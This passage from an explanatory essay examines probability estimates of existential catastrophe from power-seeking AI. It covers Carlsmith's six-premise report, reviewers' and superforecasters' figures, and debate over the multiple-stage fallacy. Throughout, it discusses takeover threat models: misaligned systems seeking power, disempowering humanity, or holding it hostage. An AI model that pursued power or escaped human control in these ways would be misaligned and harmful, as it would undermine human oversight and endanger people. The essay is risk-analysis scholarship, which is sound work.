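Thorstad's doubts concern the same premise, though his number is 150 times lower than Garfinkel's. In his review he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and a clearer account of what agentic planning and strategic awareness involve. He later explained that the usual case for expecting alignment to be difficult depends on instrumental convergence, because the case is that it's hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*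 (2026), he goes through the leading defences of instrumental convergence and argues that none establishes a version strong enough for Carlsmith's conclusion.

Carlsmith has partly conceded this. He wrote that to show AI systems would actually seek power, you also need to assess how hard their objectives, capabilities and circumstances are to control. He described that part of his report as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument.

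Still, if an argument that alignment is difficult fails, that doesn't show alignment will be easy. To get to 0.1%, you need a positive reason to be almost certain that developers will manage to align their systems, or that misaligned systems won't look attractive enough to deploy. Garfinkel had similar doubts about instrumental convergence but still gave 15%. In the comments on the reviews, one reader said he had "guffawed" at Thorstad's overall figure. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with very low probabilities, but also found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.

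### The superforecasters

The superforecasters' study was first funded by the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Open Philanthropy then took over with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Good Judgment collected separate reviews of the report from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. The reviewers then moved to a shared platform where they could question one another. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts, and everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

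Carlsmith (2023) published the medians from both rounds in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They appear here as percentages, next to his original estimates.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65 | 67.5 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 50 | 58 |
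| Damage over $1 trillion | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 76.5 | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 0.3 | 1 |

By May the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that APS systems are feasible, attractive to build and hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They nearly agreed with him on the next step, a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, giving it about a 10% chance against his 13.5%. But their medians imply about a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment, compared with 5.4% from Carlsmith's numbers.

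So the typical superforecaster didn't share Garfinkel's or Thorstad's reasons for optimism. They thought alignment would probably be hard, and put the chance of a disaster larger than Chernobyl at about one in ten. Like Aschenbrenner, they expected people to recover from such a disaster. A reader who knew only that superforecasters put the risk at 1% might wrongly conclude that they thought safe AI would be easy to build.

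Multiplying the superforecasters' six May medians gives about 0.2%, but their overall figure was 1%. Part of the gap may arise because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person, so the medians don't have to multiply consistently. Between the two rounds, though, the medians for the last three premises all fell, two of them by almost half or more, yet the overall median roughly tripled. The group had gained members by the second round, so this doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent.

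The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, probabilities for a trillion dollars of damage ranged from 0.001% to 100%. The clear overall answers ranged from 0% to 15%, and both the lowest and the highest came from people classed as AI experts. One expert gave two sets of forecasts, for two possible meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. Another forecaster's overall answer was "20% or around 0%".

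Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common but loosely defined term for AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. The median forecaster gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070 and APS systems an 80% chance. Both answers can be right, because the definitions differ and Carlsmith set a low bar for APS systems, but he wasn't sure that this justified such a large gap. The forecasters also put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of AGI at 6%, assuming AGI existed by 2070. The 1% would therefore be a poor summary of their longer-term worry about AI.

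### How much Carlsmith changed his mind

By the time Carlsmith published these results, his own estimate was above 10%, more than ten times the superforecasters' 1%. He said he had updated somewhat towards them, but not heavily. The arguments in their reviews hadn't changed his view much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

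He was especially reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, because whether disempowerment would be so bad is largely a question of ethics. That is fair, but this premise explains little of the gap. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% only raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to about 0.5%. Replacing their 5% for disempowerment itself with his 40% would multiply the product by eight, a factor more than three times as large.

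Carlsmith also saw a weakness in judging the forecasters by their written arguments. Everyone may be considering the same points but weighing them differently, and good forecasters might weigh them better without being able to explain how. Their numbers would then contain information that their reviews did not. He accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least somewhat less worried. He had also become a little more sceptical of his own view because financial markets and academic economists mostly don't expect AI to cause explosive growth.

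Carlsmith compared the result with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chances of various catastrophes. Those groups also continued to disagree. He took this as evidence that superforecasters give lower numbers "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". A participant replied under his post that most of them hadn't engaged in any depth, and that people in their subgroup had barely argued. If so, the tournament is weaker evidence about what discussion can achieve than Carlsmith assumed.

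The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the same divide among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These estimates don't depend on Carlsmith's premises, so the way he divided up the argument can't be the only source of the disagreement.

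Carlsmith and Kokotajlo had a long and more productive exchange under the reviews. Their probabilities for APS systems by 2070 looked close, at 65% for Carlsmith and 77% for Kokotajlo, but for 2030 Carlsmith gave about 20% and Kokotajlo 50%. Kokotajlo was extrapolating from how language models had improved as developers trained them with more computing power. After several rounds, they agreed that those trends would probably continue through at least a few more tenfold increases in computing power. They still disagreed about whether that would produce APS systems or just models extremely good at predicting text and passing multiple-choice tests. Kokotajlo thought people should make much the same decisions at 20% as at 50%, but Carlsmith thought the difference could matter a lot.

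## Why multiplying stages can understate the risk

The chain rule is exact, so if the chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true is above 5%, at least one of his six estimates was too low. Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply stages tend to set such estimates too low. He named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and both Soares and Kokotajlo raised it in their reviews of Carlsmith's power-seeking report.

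### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six together gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

By mid-March 2016, Trump had got through four of the stages. He still had to collect enough delegates and then win the party's convention, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of winning the nomination. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities, implied 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from that time, Yudkowsky inferred that the market price meant about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. He pointed out how overconfident those numbers would have sounded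 without a market to back them up. Trump won the nomination in July.

Trump's victory doesn't prove much by itself, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it concerns the conditional probabilities that Silver multiplied. But traders in the market also knew how many votes Trump had won and which rivals had dropped out, while Silver had to give one probability covering every way Trump might have survived the first four stages. Yudkowsky also chose the example after the forecast had gone wrong. To find out how often the method fails, you would need to include all the candidates whom forecasters dismissed in the same way and who then lost.

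Yudkowsky thought the main problem was that people don't update enough on the earlier stages and also avoid extreme probabilities. He added that lists of stages often leave out other routes to the same outcome, though he didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

### Updating on a success you have only imagined

To estimate the probability of the fifth stage correctly, Silver had to assume that Trump had already got through the first four and consider what sort of candidate could do that. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had kept his original view of Trump. This is a subtler version of the mistake made by the passenger who forgets to assume that the first train is late. Yudkowsky argued that even people who know they should assume the earlier stages have happened find it hard to adjust their estimates enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

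The effect can be large. Suppose a new candidate is equally likely to be a passing fad, with a 10% chance of surviving each stage, or a strong contender, with a 90% chance. Your probability for the first stage is then 50%. If she survives it, she is probably a strong contender, so your probability for the second stage should rise to 82%. For the third it should be 89%, and for later stages it stays close to 90%. Multiplying the probabilities for all six stages gives about 27%. If you had used 50% for every stage, you would have got 1.6%, a seventeenth of the right answer.

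Soares applied this reasoning to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that the future usually surprises people, so if it does follow the first one or two stages on somebody's list, an underlying cause probably makes the later stages likely too. People should therefore be much more confident in the later stages, assuming the earlier ones happen.

Carlsmith agreed and considered what the underlying cause might be in his own argument. One candidate was a fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities jump so quickly that one system or a few get far ahead of everyone else. Another was that civilisation is generally incompetent. The third, "Eliezer is right about stuff in general", has nothing to do with AI itself. If Yudkowsky predicted several steps that you thought unlikely, and they all happened, you should trust him more about the remaining ones, even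 if you still don't see why he expects them. Carlsmith even suggested a two-step argument along these lines, in which you first estimate how likely human-level AI is by 2070, and then how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens next.

But Carlsmith didn't think all his premises had a common cause. The technical difficulty of alignment, for instance, seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond to it. He saw the strongest link between a trillion dollars of damage and permanent disempowerment, and was considering changing his probability for disempowerment because of it.

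The reviewers' answers suggest that some of the premises are linked in people's minds. Reviewers who gave a high number to one premise tended to give high numbers to others, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises are positive. (This leaves out the second anonymous reviewer, whose answers are hard to interpret, and divides Soares's merged numbers evenly among the premises they cover.) If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of getting at least 13 positive ones would be about 0.4%.

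The pairs aren't independent, though, because they all come from the same eleven people. One or two reviewers who are pessimistic about everything can make most of the pairs correlate, and dividing Soares's numbers evenly also adds some correlation. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that anyone had made Silver's mistake. Someone who expects AI systems to be extremely powerful should give several premises high probabilities, and may have conditioned each one correctly.

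A shared cause can also make the product too high. If Carlsmith overestimated how capable AI systems will be, he probably set several of his probabilities too high. If all six were twice what they should be, their product would be 64 times too high.

### Staying near the middle

People often hesitate to say 95% or 2%, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Soares pointed out that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about every stage will give each one a probability of around one half, so the total for *n* stages will be around 1 in 2ⁿ. Six stages give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two totals, and Soares worried that the probabilities behind it were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

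Splitting a premise into parts shouldn't change its probability. If you give a premise 40% and split it into two equally likely parts, you have to give each about 63%, because 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.40. Someone reluctant to go far above 50% might give each part 50%, which lowers the premise to 25%. More splits could bring it close to zero.

A commenter under Carlsmith's post of the reviews argued that giving a premise 100% has the same effect as leaving it off the list, so people should be no more reluctant to do it. For example, nobody lists the premise that the universe won't collapse before 2070. But if you added ten such premises and gave each one 99%, your final probability would fall by almost a tenth.

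Soares tested the effect on himself. His numbers for Carlsmith's three-premise version multiply to 77%. He then predicted that the six-premise version would give him a lower total, and quickly wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer list lowered his total by eight percentage points, even though he knew about the bias and was looking for it. This inconsistency is small compared with the factor of eight between 1.6% and 12.5%.

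Carlsmith's two versions don't fit Soares's formula well. If he had kept all his numbers near one half, his three-premise total would have been about eight times his six-premise total. Instead, the three-premise total was 4.55% and the six-premise total was 5.14%. If every premise within a version had the same probability, those totals would require 36% per premise in the short version and 61% in the long one, so he clearly didn't default to the same middling number in both. But he already knew the first total when he wrote the second version, and he was trying to be consistent. He may have worked backwards from an answer that seemed sensible, in which case we can't use the second version to check whether the first was biased.

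More fundamentally, this bias can't show on its own that 5% is too low, because a pull towards the middle raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones. If the right probability for each of six stages is 90%, the overall probability is 53%, but someone who lowers every stage to 70% gets 12%. If the right probability for each stage is 10%, the overall probability is one in a million, and someone who raises every stage to 30% gets a result more than 700 times too high. Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty 0.1%, could therefore say that reviewers who stayed near the middle had exaggerated the risk. The bias understates the risk only if the right probabilities are mostly high, and showing that they are requires arguments about AI.

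### The argument over the 80%

Yudkowsky was still citing Carlsmith's report in 2025, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Commenting on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris's post about the benefits of pursuing modest, practical changes at AI companies, he asked how the "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he said had involved only "an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

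Another commenter replied that this was false. Carlsmith had put 80% on there being strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a stronger claim than that someone would try, and concerns a narrower kind of AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still agreed with him that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy and was wrong in important ways, partly because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. But the commenter's own probability for the incentives premise was around 90%, perhaps 95%, not far from Carlsmith's 80%.

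A third participant offered to bet that even 90% was too low. He couldn't think of a reasonable definition of "strong incentives" that the world hadn't already met, and suggested that spending of more than a billion dollars a year should count. The person defending 90% agreed that people would pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system if they could have one immediately, but reserved the other 10% for the possibility that some other kind of AI would be more useful by the time APS systems were feasible. That was also Carlsmith's main reason for giving 80% rather than 100%.

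AI companies have since put enormous effort into building agents, so Carlsmith's 80% looks low in hindsight. One person in the discussion objected to calling this obvious, because people who already know what happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. This premise can't explain much of the disagreement about the total. If Carlsmith had given it 100% and changed nothing else, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 6.4%.

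### Do people's products match their direct estimates?

If multiplying stages lowers people's answers, their products should be lower than their direct estimates, meaning the probabilities they would give to the final outcome without multiplying. The reviews are little help in checking this, because in nine of the twelve the overall probability is the product of the premise probabilities, apart from rounding. Lifland's premises multiply to 30% and Tarsney's to 3.5%, and those are the overall probabilities they gave. Most reviewers seem to have simply multiplied, which would leave no direct estimate to compare with the product.

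Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He said his real view was more pessimistic than the product for reasons connected with the multiple-stage fallacy. To get 65% while keeping his 77% for timelines, he would have needed the other five premises to average almost 97%. The lowest number he gave any of them was 75%, for alignment difficulty. Soares also put his overall estimate above his product. Both already believed that multiplying stages biases the result downward, and they deliberately corrected for it. Their overall estimates therefore reflect how large they thought the correction should be and aren't independent evidence that it was needed.

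Garfinkel is a more interesting case because he was sceptical of the risk. The probabilities he gave the premises multiply to 0.4%, which he reported as his overall probability, but he later wrote in the comments that he was surprised by how small it was. He would have predicted "closer to a couple percent", roughly five times as much. He thought that having so many premises might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument needs them all.

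Garfinkel's product may have been right and his hunch wrong. People use breakdowns partly because they don't trust their hunches about complicated events. Carlsmith faced the same choice when he reconsidered his 5%, and he went with his overall judgement. Neither could check his choice against an outcome, so such a gap shows that the two numbers are inconsistent, but not which one should change.

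The gap between the product of the superforecasters' final medians (0.2%) and their overall 1% resembles Garfinkel's, but it could have appeared even if every forecaster had multiplied perfectly. Imagine three forecasters and two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Bill | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cara | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| *Median* | 20% | 20% | 18% |

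The two premise medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the forecasters' totals is 18%. If Cara had given both premises 90%, the premise medians would multiply to 81%, but the median total would still be 18%. So multiplying the premise medians can understate or overstate the median total, depending on how the forecasters' answers combine.

The product of the superforecasters' stage estimates has been both above and below their overall estimate. Their first-round medians, from September 2022, multiply to about 0.9%, three times the 0.3% they gave overall. Anyone who treats the May 2023 gap as evidence that multiplying makes people too optimistic would have to treat the September 2022 gap as evidence that it makes them too pessimistic.

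Good Judgment also described the multiple-stage fallacy to the superforecasters and asked whether multiplying their probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly and, if so, in which direction. Their answers could show whether each person's own estimates were consistent, which the medians can't show. But *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives only the wording of the question, without a tally of the answers.

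### When an argument really does have several steps

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some claims do require many separate things to happen. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It makes sense to split this into stages and multiply their probabilities, and the result should be tiny. Even here the stages aren't perfectly independent. If you do win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to wonder how the predictor knew, and perhaps take the rest of the prediction more seriously.

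Carlsmith thought an argument should be split at its natural divisions, and that a cause linking several stages should have its own premise. A forecaster who thinks Trump's chances mostly depend on whether he is a very effective campaigner should first estimate the probability that he is, and then estimate his chances of the nomination both if he is and if he isn't. For AI, Carlsmith thought at least three claims were separate, because reasonable people could be unsure about them for mostly unrelated reasons: that powerful AI will arrive by 2070, that alignment is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it and die as a result. Soares agreed that some arguments do require several separate claims to be true, but still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low.

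Yudkowsky's original post also attacked Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them with future technology, would work. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned each number on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society hadn't already collapsed. He also hadn't set out to make the result small. He wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the probability had exceeded a threshold he had chosen beforehand.

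Kaufman admitted that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and then reason as though you had seen them. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Someone would then be much more likely to develop the technology for reviving people. To condition each step properly on the earlier successes, Kaufman would have had to think through explanations like this for about thirty steps.

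He had also corrected a version of the middling-number problem. His first attempt included so many categories for things going wrong in "other" ways that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. In a later version he reduced them and removed the steps he thought almost certain to go well. So someone who rechecks a breakdown can catch at least some of these errors, though Yudkowsky still considered the revised version a trick for manipulating people's biases.

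Kaufman's best evidence for the method came from business. Companies routinely predict how many people will buy something by estimating the share who complete each step, from first hearing about it to paying, and multiplying those shares. He said this works fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly. But a company can count how many customers completed each step last month. Nobody can do that for alignment or disempowerment, so the example supports multiplying good estimates more than multiplying guesses.

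A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that gave superforecasters their name, said in the same debate that breaking questions into stages was something "the top forecasters would use all the time". He didn't recall anyone finding it inaccurate. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that people can multiply stages and still forecast very well. Those forecasters were mostly answering questions that would be settled fairly soon, so they could notice if their multiplied probabilities kept coming out too low.

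A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and divided its argument into five stages. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If someone does, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If ordinary training fails, he gave a 70% chance that better alignment methods work, and if those fail too, a 60% chance that a near miss persuades people to shut the systems down. Finally, he gave a 20% chance that even a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity. The chance that all five protections fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He called this number insanely high and wanted the world to do much more about the risk.

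Bentham's Bulldog argued that he hadn't committed the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had explicitly assumed that the earlier protections had failed. He thought people also made the opposite mistake of forgetting how many claims an argument needs. He considered Silver's case different from his own because a candidate who wins three stages will probably win the rest, while an AI system that comes out of ordinary training misaligned might still be fixable by other means.

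Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't mean you have done it properly. He objected particularly to Bentham's Bulldog taking "the outside view" on each step, which means judging it by general experience rather than its details. Harms imagined someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence one year at a time. A 99% chance of survival seems a reasonable outside view for any particular year, such as 2093, but over a hundred years it implies a 63% chance that everyone dies. The person would reach that result by picking a sensible-looking number for each year, without thinking about what the world would be like in 2093.

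Multiplying stages may understate the risk in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate, which gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing safe systems and better methods a 70% chance if it fails. If ordinary training fails, alignment is harder than he expected, which should make him less hopeful about the better methods too. He might answer that the second 70% already accounts for this, because he would otherwise have rated those methods higher. If he lowered that figure to 50%, his total would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%, and if he also lowered the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, it would reach about 6.5%. These changes matter, but he would need much larger ones to approach Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

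### Experiments on splitting a judgment

Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they break a problem into parts. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong and colleagues (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer a problem either directly or in a version already divided into parts. People did better with the divided version, especially on problems they knew little about. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong then reanalysed two published studies and found a more limited benefit. Dividing the problem improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain numbers, but not on six others.

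These experiments are some encouragement to people who use breakdowns, since we know little about AI takeover. But in the reanalysis, people were estimating quantities, not probabilities. When people estimate a quantity by multiplying several factors, they may guess too high on one and too low on another, and the errors partly cancel. If the right probabilities in a chain are all high and people guess too low on every one, the errors compound and the product is too low.

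*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* is closer to Carlsmith's case because it tested probabilities. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, sometimes giving a probability directly and sometimes building it up from conditional probabilities based on a related event. The built-up probabilities were more accurate and changed less when the students answered again.

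However, the students used a different kind of breakdown, similar to working out the total chance of missing the train connection, whether or not the first train is late. Carlsmith's chain follows only the branch on which every premise is true, and it has six steps, so there are more chances to misjudge a conditional probability.

Other experiments support Soares's claim about middling numbers. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), found that people lean towards giving each possibility they consider an equal probability. The wording of a question can change which possibilities they consider, even when the correct answer stays the same. If you ask how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and start from one half. If you ask how likely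 it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days and start from one seventh.

Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found the same bias when an analyst supplies the list of possibilities. They suggested that people start by giving each possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, also supported the effect, but described it as more nuanced and dependent on context than expected.

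All six of Carlsmith's premises are either true or false, so this research suggests that his reviewers may have started from one half on each. Direct estimates may have the same problem, because "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2070?" is also a yes-or-no question. Someone who starts from one half and adjusts too little will give a number that is too high if the risk is small. A direct estimate can therefore be higher than a product because the product is biased downwards, the direct estimate is biased upwards, or both.

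*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post reviewing this literature, quotes a warning from a survey of forecasting research that splitting a question isn't guaranteed to help. It can make people less accurate if the parts are harder to think about or less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many parts that people get tired. Carlsmith's later premises could easily have this problem. To answer the fifth, a reviewer has to imagine that developers have built dangerous systems that have already done over a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge whether people would lose control for good.

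A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, thought it was a mistake to look for a general verdict on splitting questions, because some ways of doing it obviously help and others obviously don't. The post concluded more narrowly that there is little evidence that multiplying stages improves forecasts of whether an event will happen. A small experiment could help to find out whether it does, by having forecasters answer short-range questions both directly and in stages, varying the number of stages between people, and comparing both sets of answers with what happened.

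## Routes the chain leaves out, and the same argument built from survival

Multiplying Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true. That equals the chance of catastrophe only if a catastrophe requires all six to be true. The train example had the same gap, because a passenger could also miss the connection by going to the wrong platform.

The law of total probability supplies the missing part. Let C stand for a catastrophe and A for the claim that all six premises are true:

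P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

If all six premises are true, a catastrophe has happened, so P(C | A) is 1. P(A) is Carlsmith's 5.1%. Now suppose there is a 2% chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false:

P(C) = 0.051 × 1 + 0.949 × 0.02 = 0.070

The 2% sounds negligible, but it applies to nearly 95% of possible futures, so it raises the total by more than a third.

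### How much the omitted routes could add

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares thought some of the risk came from futures that don't quite fit the premises. When Carlsmith asked which ones, Soares mostly meant futures in which someone unintentionally deploys a misaligned APS system that didn't look attractive to deploy. He also expected the future to break some clause of the premises in a way nobody had thought of. Carlsmith added that people might build dangerous systems without strong incentives to do so, or that alignment might turn out to be easy and people might botch it anyway.

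Carlsmith didn't think there were many others. Almost any story of AI takeover needs APS systems to be feasible and includes enormous damage, the loss of human control and a catastrophic result. That leaves incentives and alignment difficulty as the premises a takeover could most easily bypass. He again doubted that such scenarios made up more than half of the risk. If they made up a third, the total risk would be 7.7%.

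The incentives premise fails in 13% of his futures, and the alignment premise fails in another 31%. If all the omitted routes start there, the average risk in those futures has to be between about 2% and 5% to add the one or two percentage points he allowed in the report. To add as much risk as the whole chain, it has to be nearly 12%. He gives a risk of about 25% to futures in which the first three premises are all true. One or two points therefore seems reasonable but perhaps a little low, because the 31% includes futures in which aligned systems are only somewhat harder to build and a careless developer could still neglect safety.

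These are all routes to a takeover by misaligned AI, the only kind of catastrophe that Carlsmith set out to estimate. Lifland's premises multiply to 30%, but he predicted that his estimate for existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way would be 35 to 40%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* goes further and rates existential catastrophe as comparably likely whether people keep or lose control of AGI. If that is right, a model of takeover alone could miss much of the danger.

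### What if survival needs several things to go right?

Carlsmith's chain gives humanity six ways to escape, and any one of them is enough. Someone who gave every premise 50% would therefore conclude that humanity has a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares thought Carlsmith had put the requirements on the wrong side. As an illustration, he listed three things that humanity might need in order to reach 2070 alive:

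- at least twenty years to prepare
- a technical alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these weren't his numbers, but the result is very close to the 77% he got from Carlsmith's three-premise version.

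Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that it assumes humanity needs all three things. People might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The calculation again leaves out a term, this time the chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing. If that chance is 30%, humanity's total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or about 46%, and the risk in Soares's illustration falls from 77.5% to 54%.

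Soares wanted people to reconcile a list of requirements for catastrophe with a list of requirements for survival. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 5.1% and a 22.5% chance that humanity meets all three of Soares's conditions and so survives. Together these cover less than 28% of possible futures. The person still has to decide how the other 72% turn out, and neither list helps with that. They may count nearly all of those futures as safe if they look only at Carlsmith's chain, or all of them as lost if they look only at Soares's list.

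Lifland had a related complaint that the report's wording encouraged readers to ask whether people could avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask whether people could reach a state in which catastrophe had become extremely unlikely. He compared such states to "win conditions" in a strategy board game, positions from which a player is fairly confident of winning. In one example, the leading developers slow down, use less dangerous AI to stop anyone else from building a misaligned APS system, and spend the extra time on alignment research.

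This matters most if there are many developers. Lifland suspected that Carlsmith's premises led people to imagine one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But until somebody reaches a safe state, new developers can keep trying. If twenty developers each have an independent 97% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the chance that all of them avoid one is only about 54%. So very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises might be correct, even though they would feel overconfident.

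Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of reaching a good state would bring in too many other things, including misuse, disasters unrelated to AI and futures that are merely mediocre. He agreed that the report could have emphasised more the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that people could ignore mediocre futures and still ask which states are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

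Lifland's objection is more persuasive for the long term than for the period up to Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. Humanity could reach 2070 without a takeover and still be in a precarious position, which under Carlsmith's premises correctly counts as no catastrophe so far. The twenty developers also wouldn't be independent in practice, because they would copy one another's methods and governments might stop the rest after the first serious failure.

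### The same bias in reverse

The calculation with twenty developers also shows how easily someone can make a risk look large. Suppose there are twelve mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The total risk is 12%, but someone reluctant to go below 5% for any route will get 60%. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes this sum too high, just as it makes the product too low in the multiple-stage fallacy.

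People who think AI is very dangerous don't usually add up such a list. They are more likely to say only that any of several routes could lead to catastrophe, so nobody can check whether they have given each route too much weight. A list of requirements for survival can also exaggerate the risk. If someone names ten things humanity needs and gives each a 90% chance, the chances multiply to a 35% chance of survival, and each extra requirement lowers it further.

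Harms's example of surviving superintelligence one year at a time has this form. He used it against Bentham's Bulldog, but it is at least as good a warning to pessimists, because the mistake in it makes the future look far too dangerous.

### The argument over five protections

Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five protections fail. Harms argued that even if each chance were conditioned properly, the five stages wouldn't cover every way superintelligence could end in disaster. People could use an aligned system to do something horrific. A single power-hungry system could hold humanity hostage with a weapon that kills all life, even if most other systems were aligned. People could also lose power gradually, as AI outcompeted them or they gave up more and more of their humanity to keep up. Harms added that there are probably dangers nobody has thought of, because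 the story in which humans stay in charge also depends on plenty of assumptions.

Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse a probability of 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment. If the two don't overlap, his total is 10.6%. The 2.6% figure alone understates how much he worried about AI overall.

Harms counted misuse as support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the title would be true however everyone died. In a footnote he admitted that this came close to defending an easier claim than the book's main one, that the AI itself will decide to defeat humanity.

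Harms had a better point about the "if" in the book's title. The title describes what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so futures in which nobody does aren't evidence against it. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms privately that his 10% for never building it covered the very distant future and included the possibility of a global ban. Harms thought a shutdown after a near miss belonged in the same category. Without those two protections, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is roughly the risk Bentham's Bulldog would see if people built superintelligence and had no way to shut it down. That is nearly three times his original number but still far from Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Most of the remaining disagreement is about alignment, since his figure would rise to 80% if he were sure that both ordinary training and better methods would fail.

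Harms also questioned whether ordinary training and better alignment methods should be separate stages. Some of the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gave for trusting the better methods involved reinforcement learning, which his argument assumes has already failed by that point. Counting the same protection twice makes survival look more likely than it is. Harms suggested combining the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This doesn't change the product, but 91% may be harder to believe than two separate figures of 70%.

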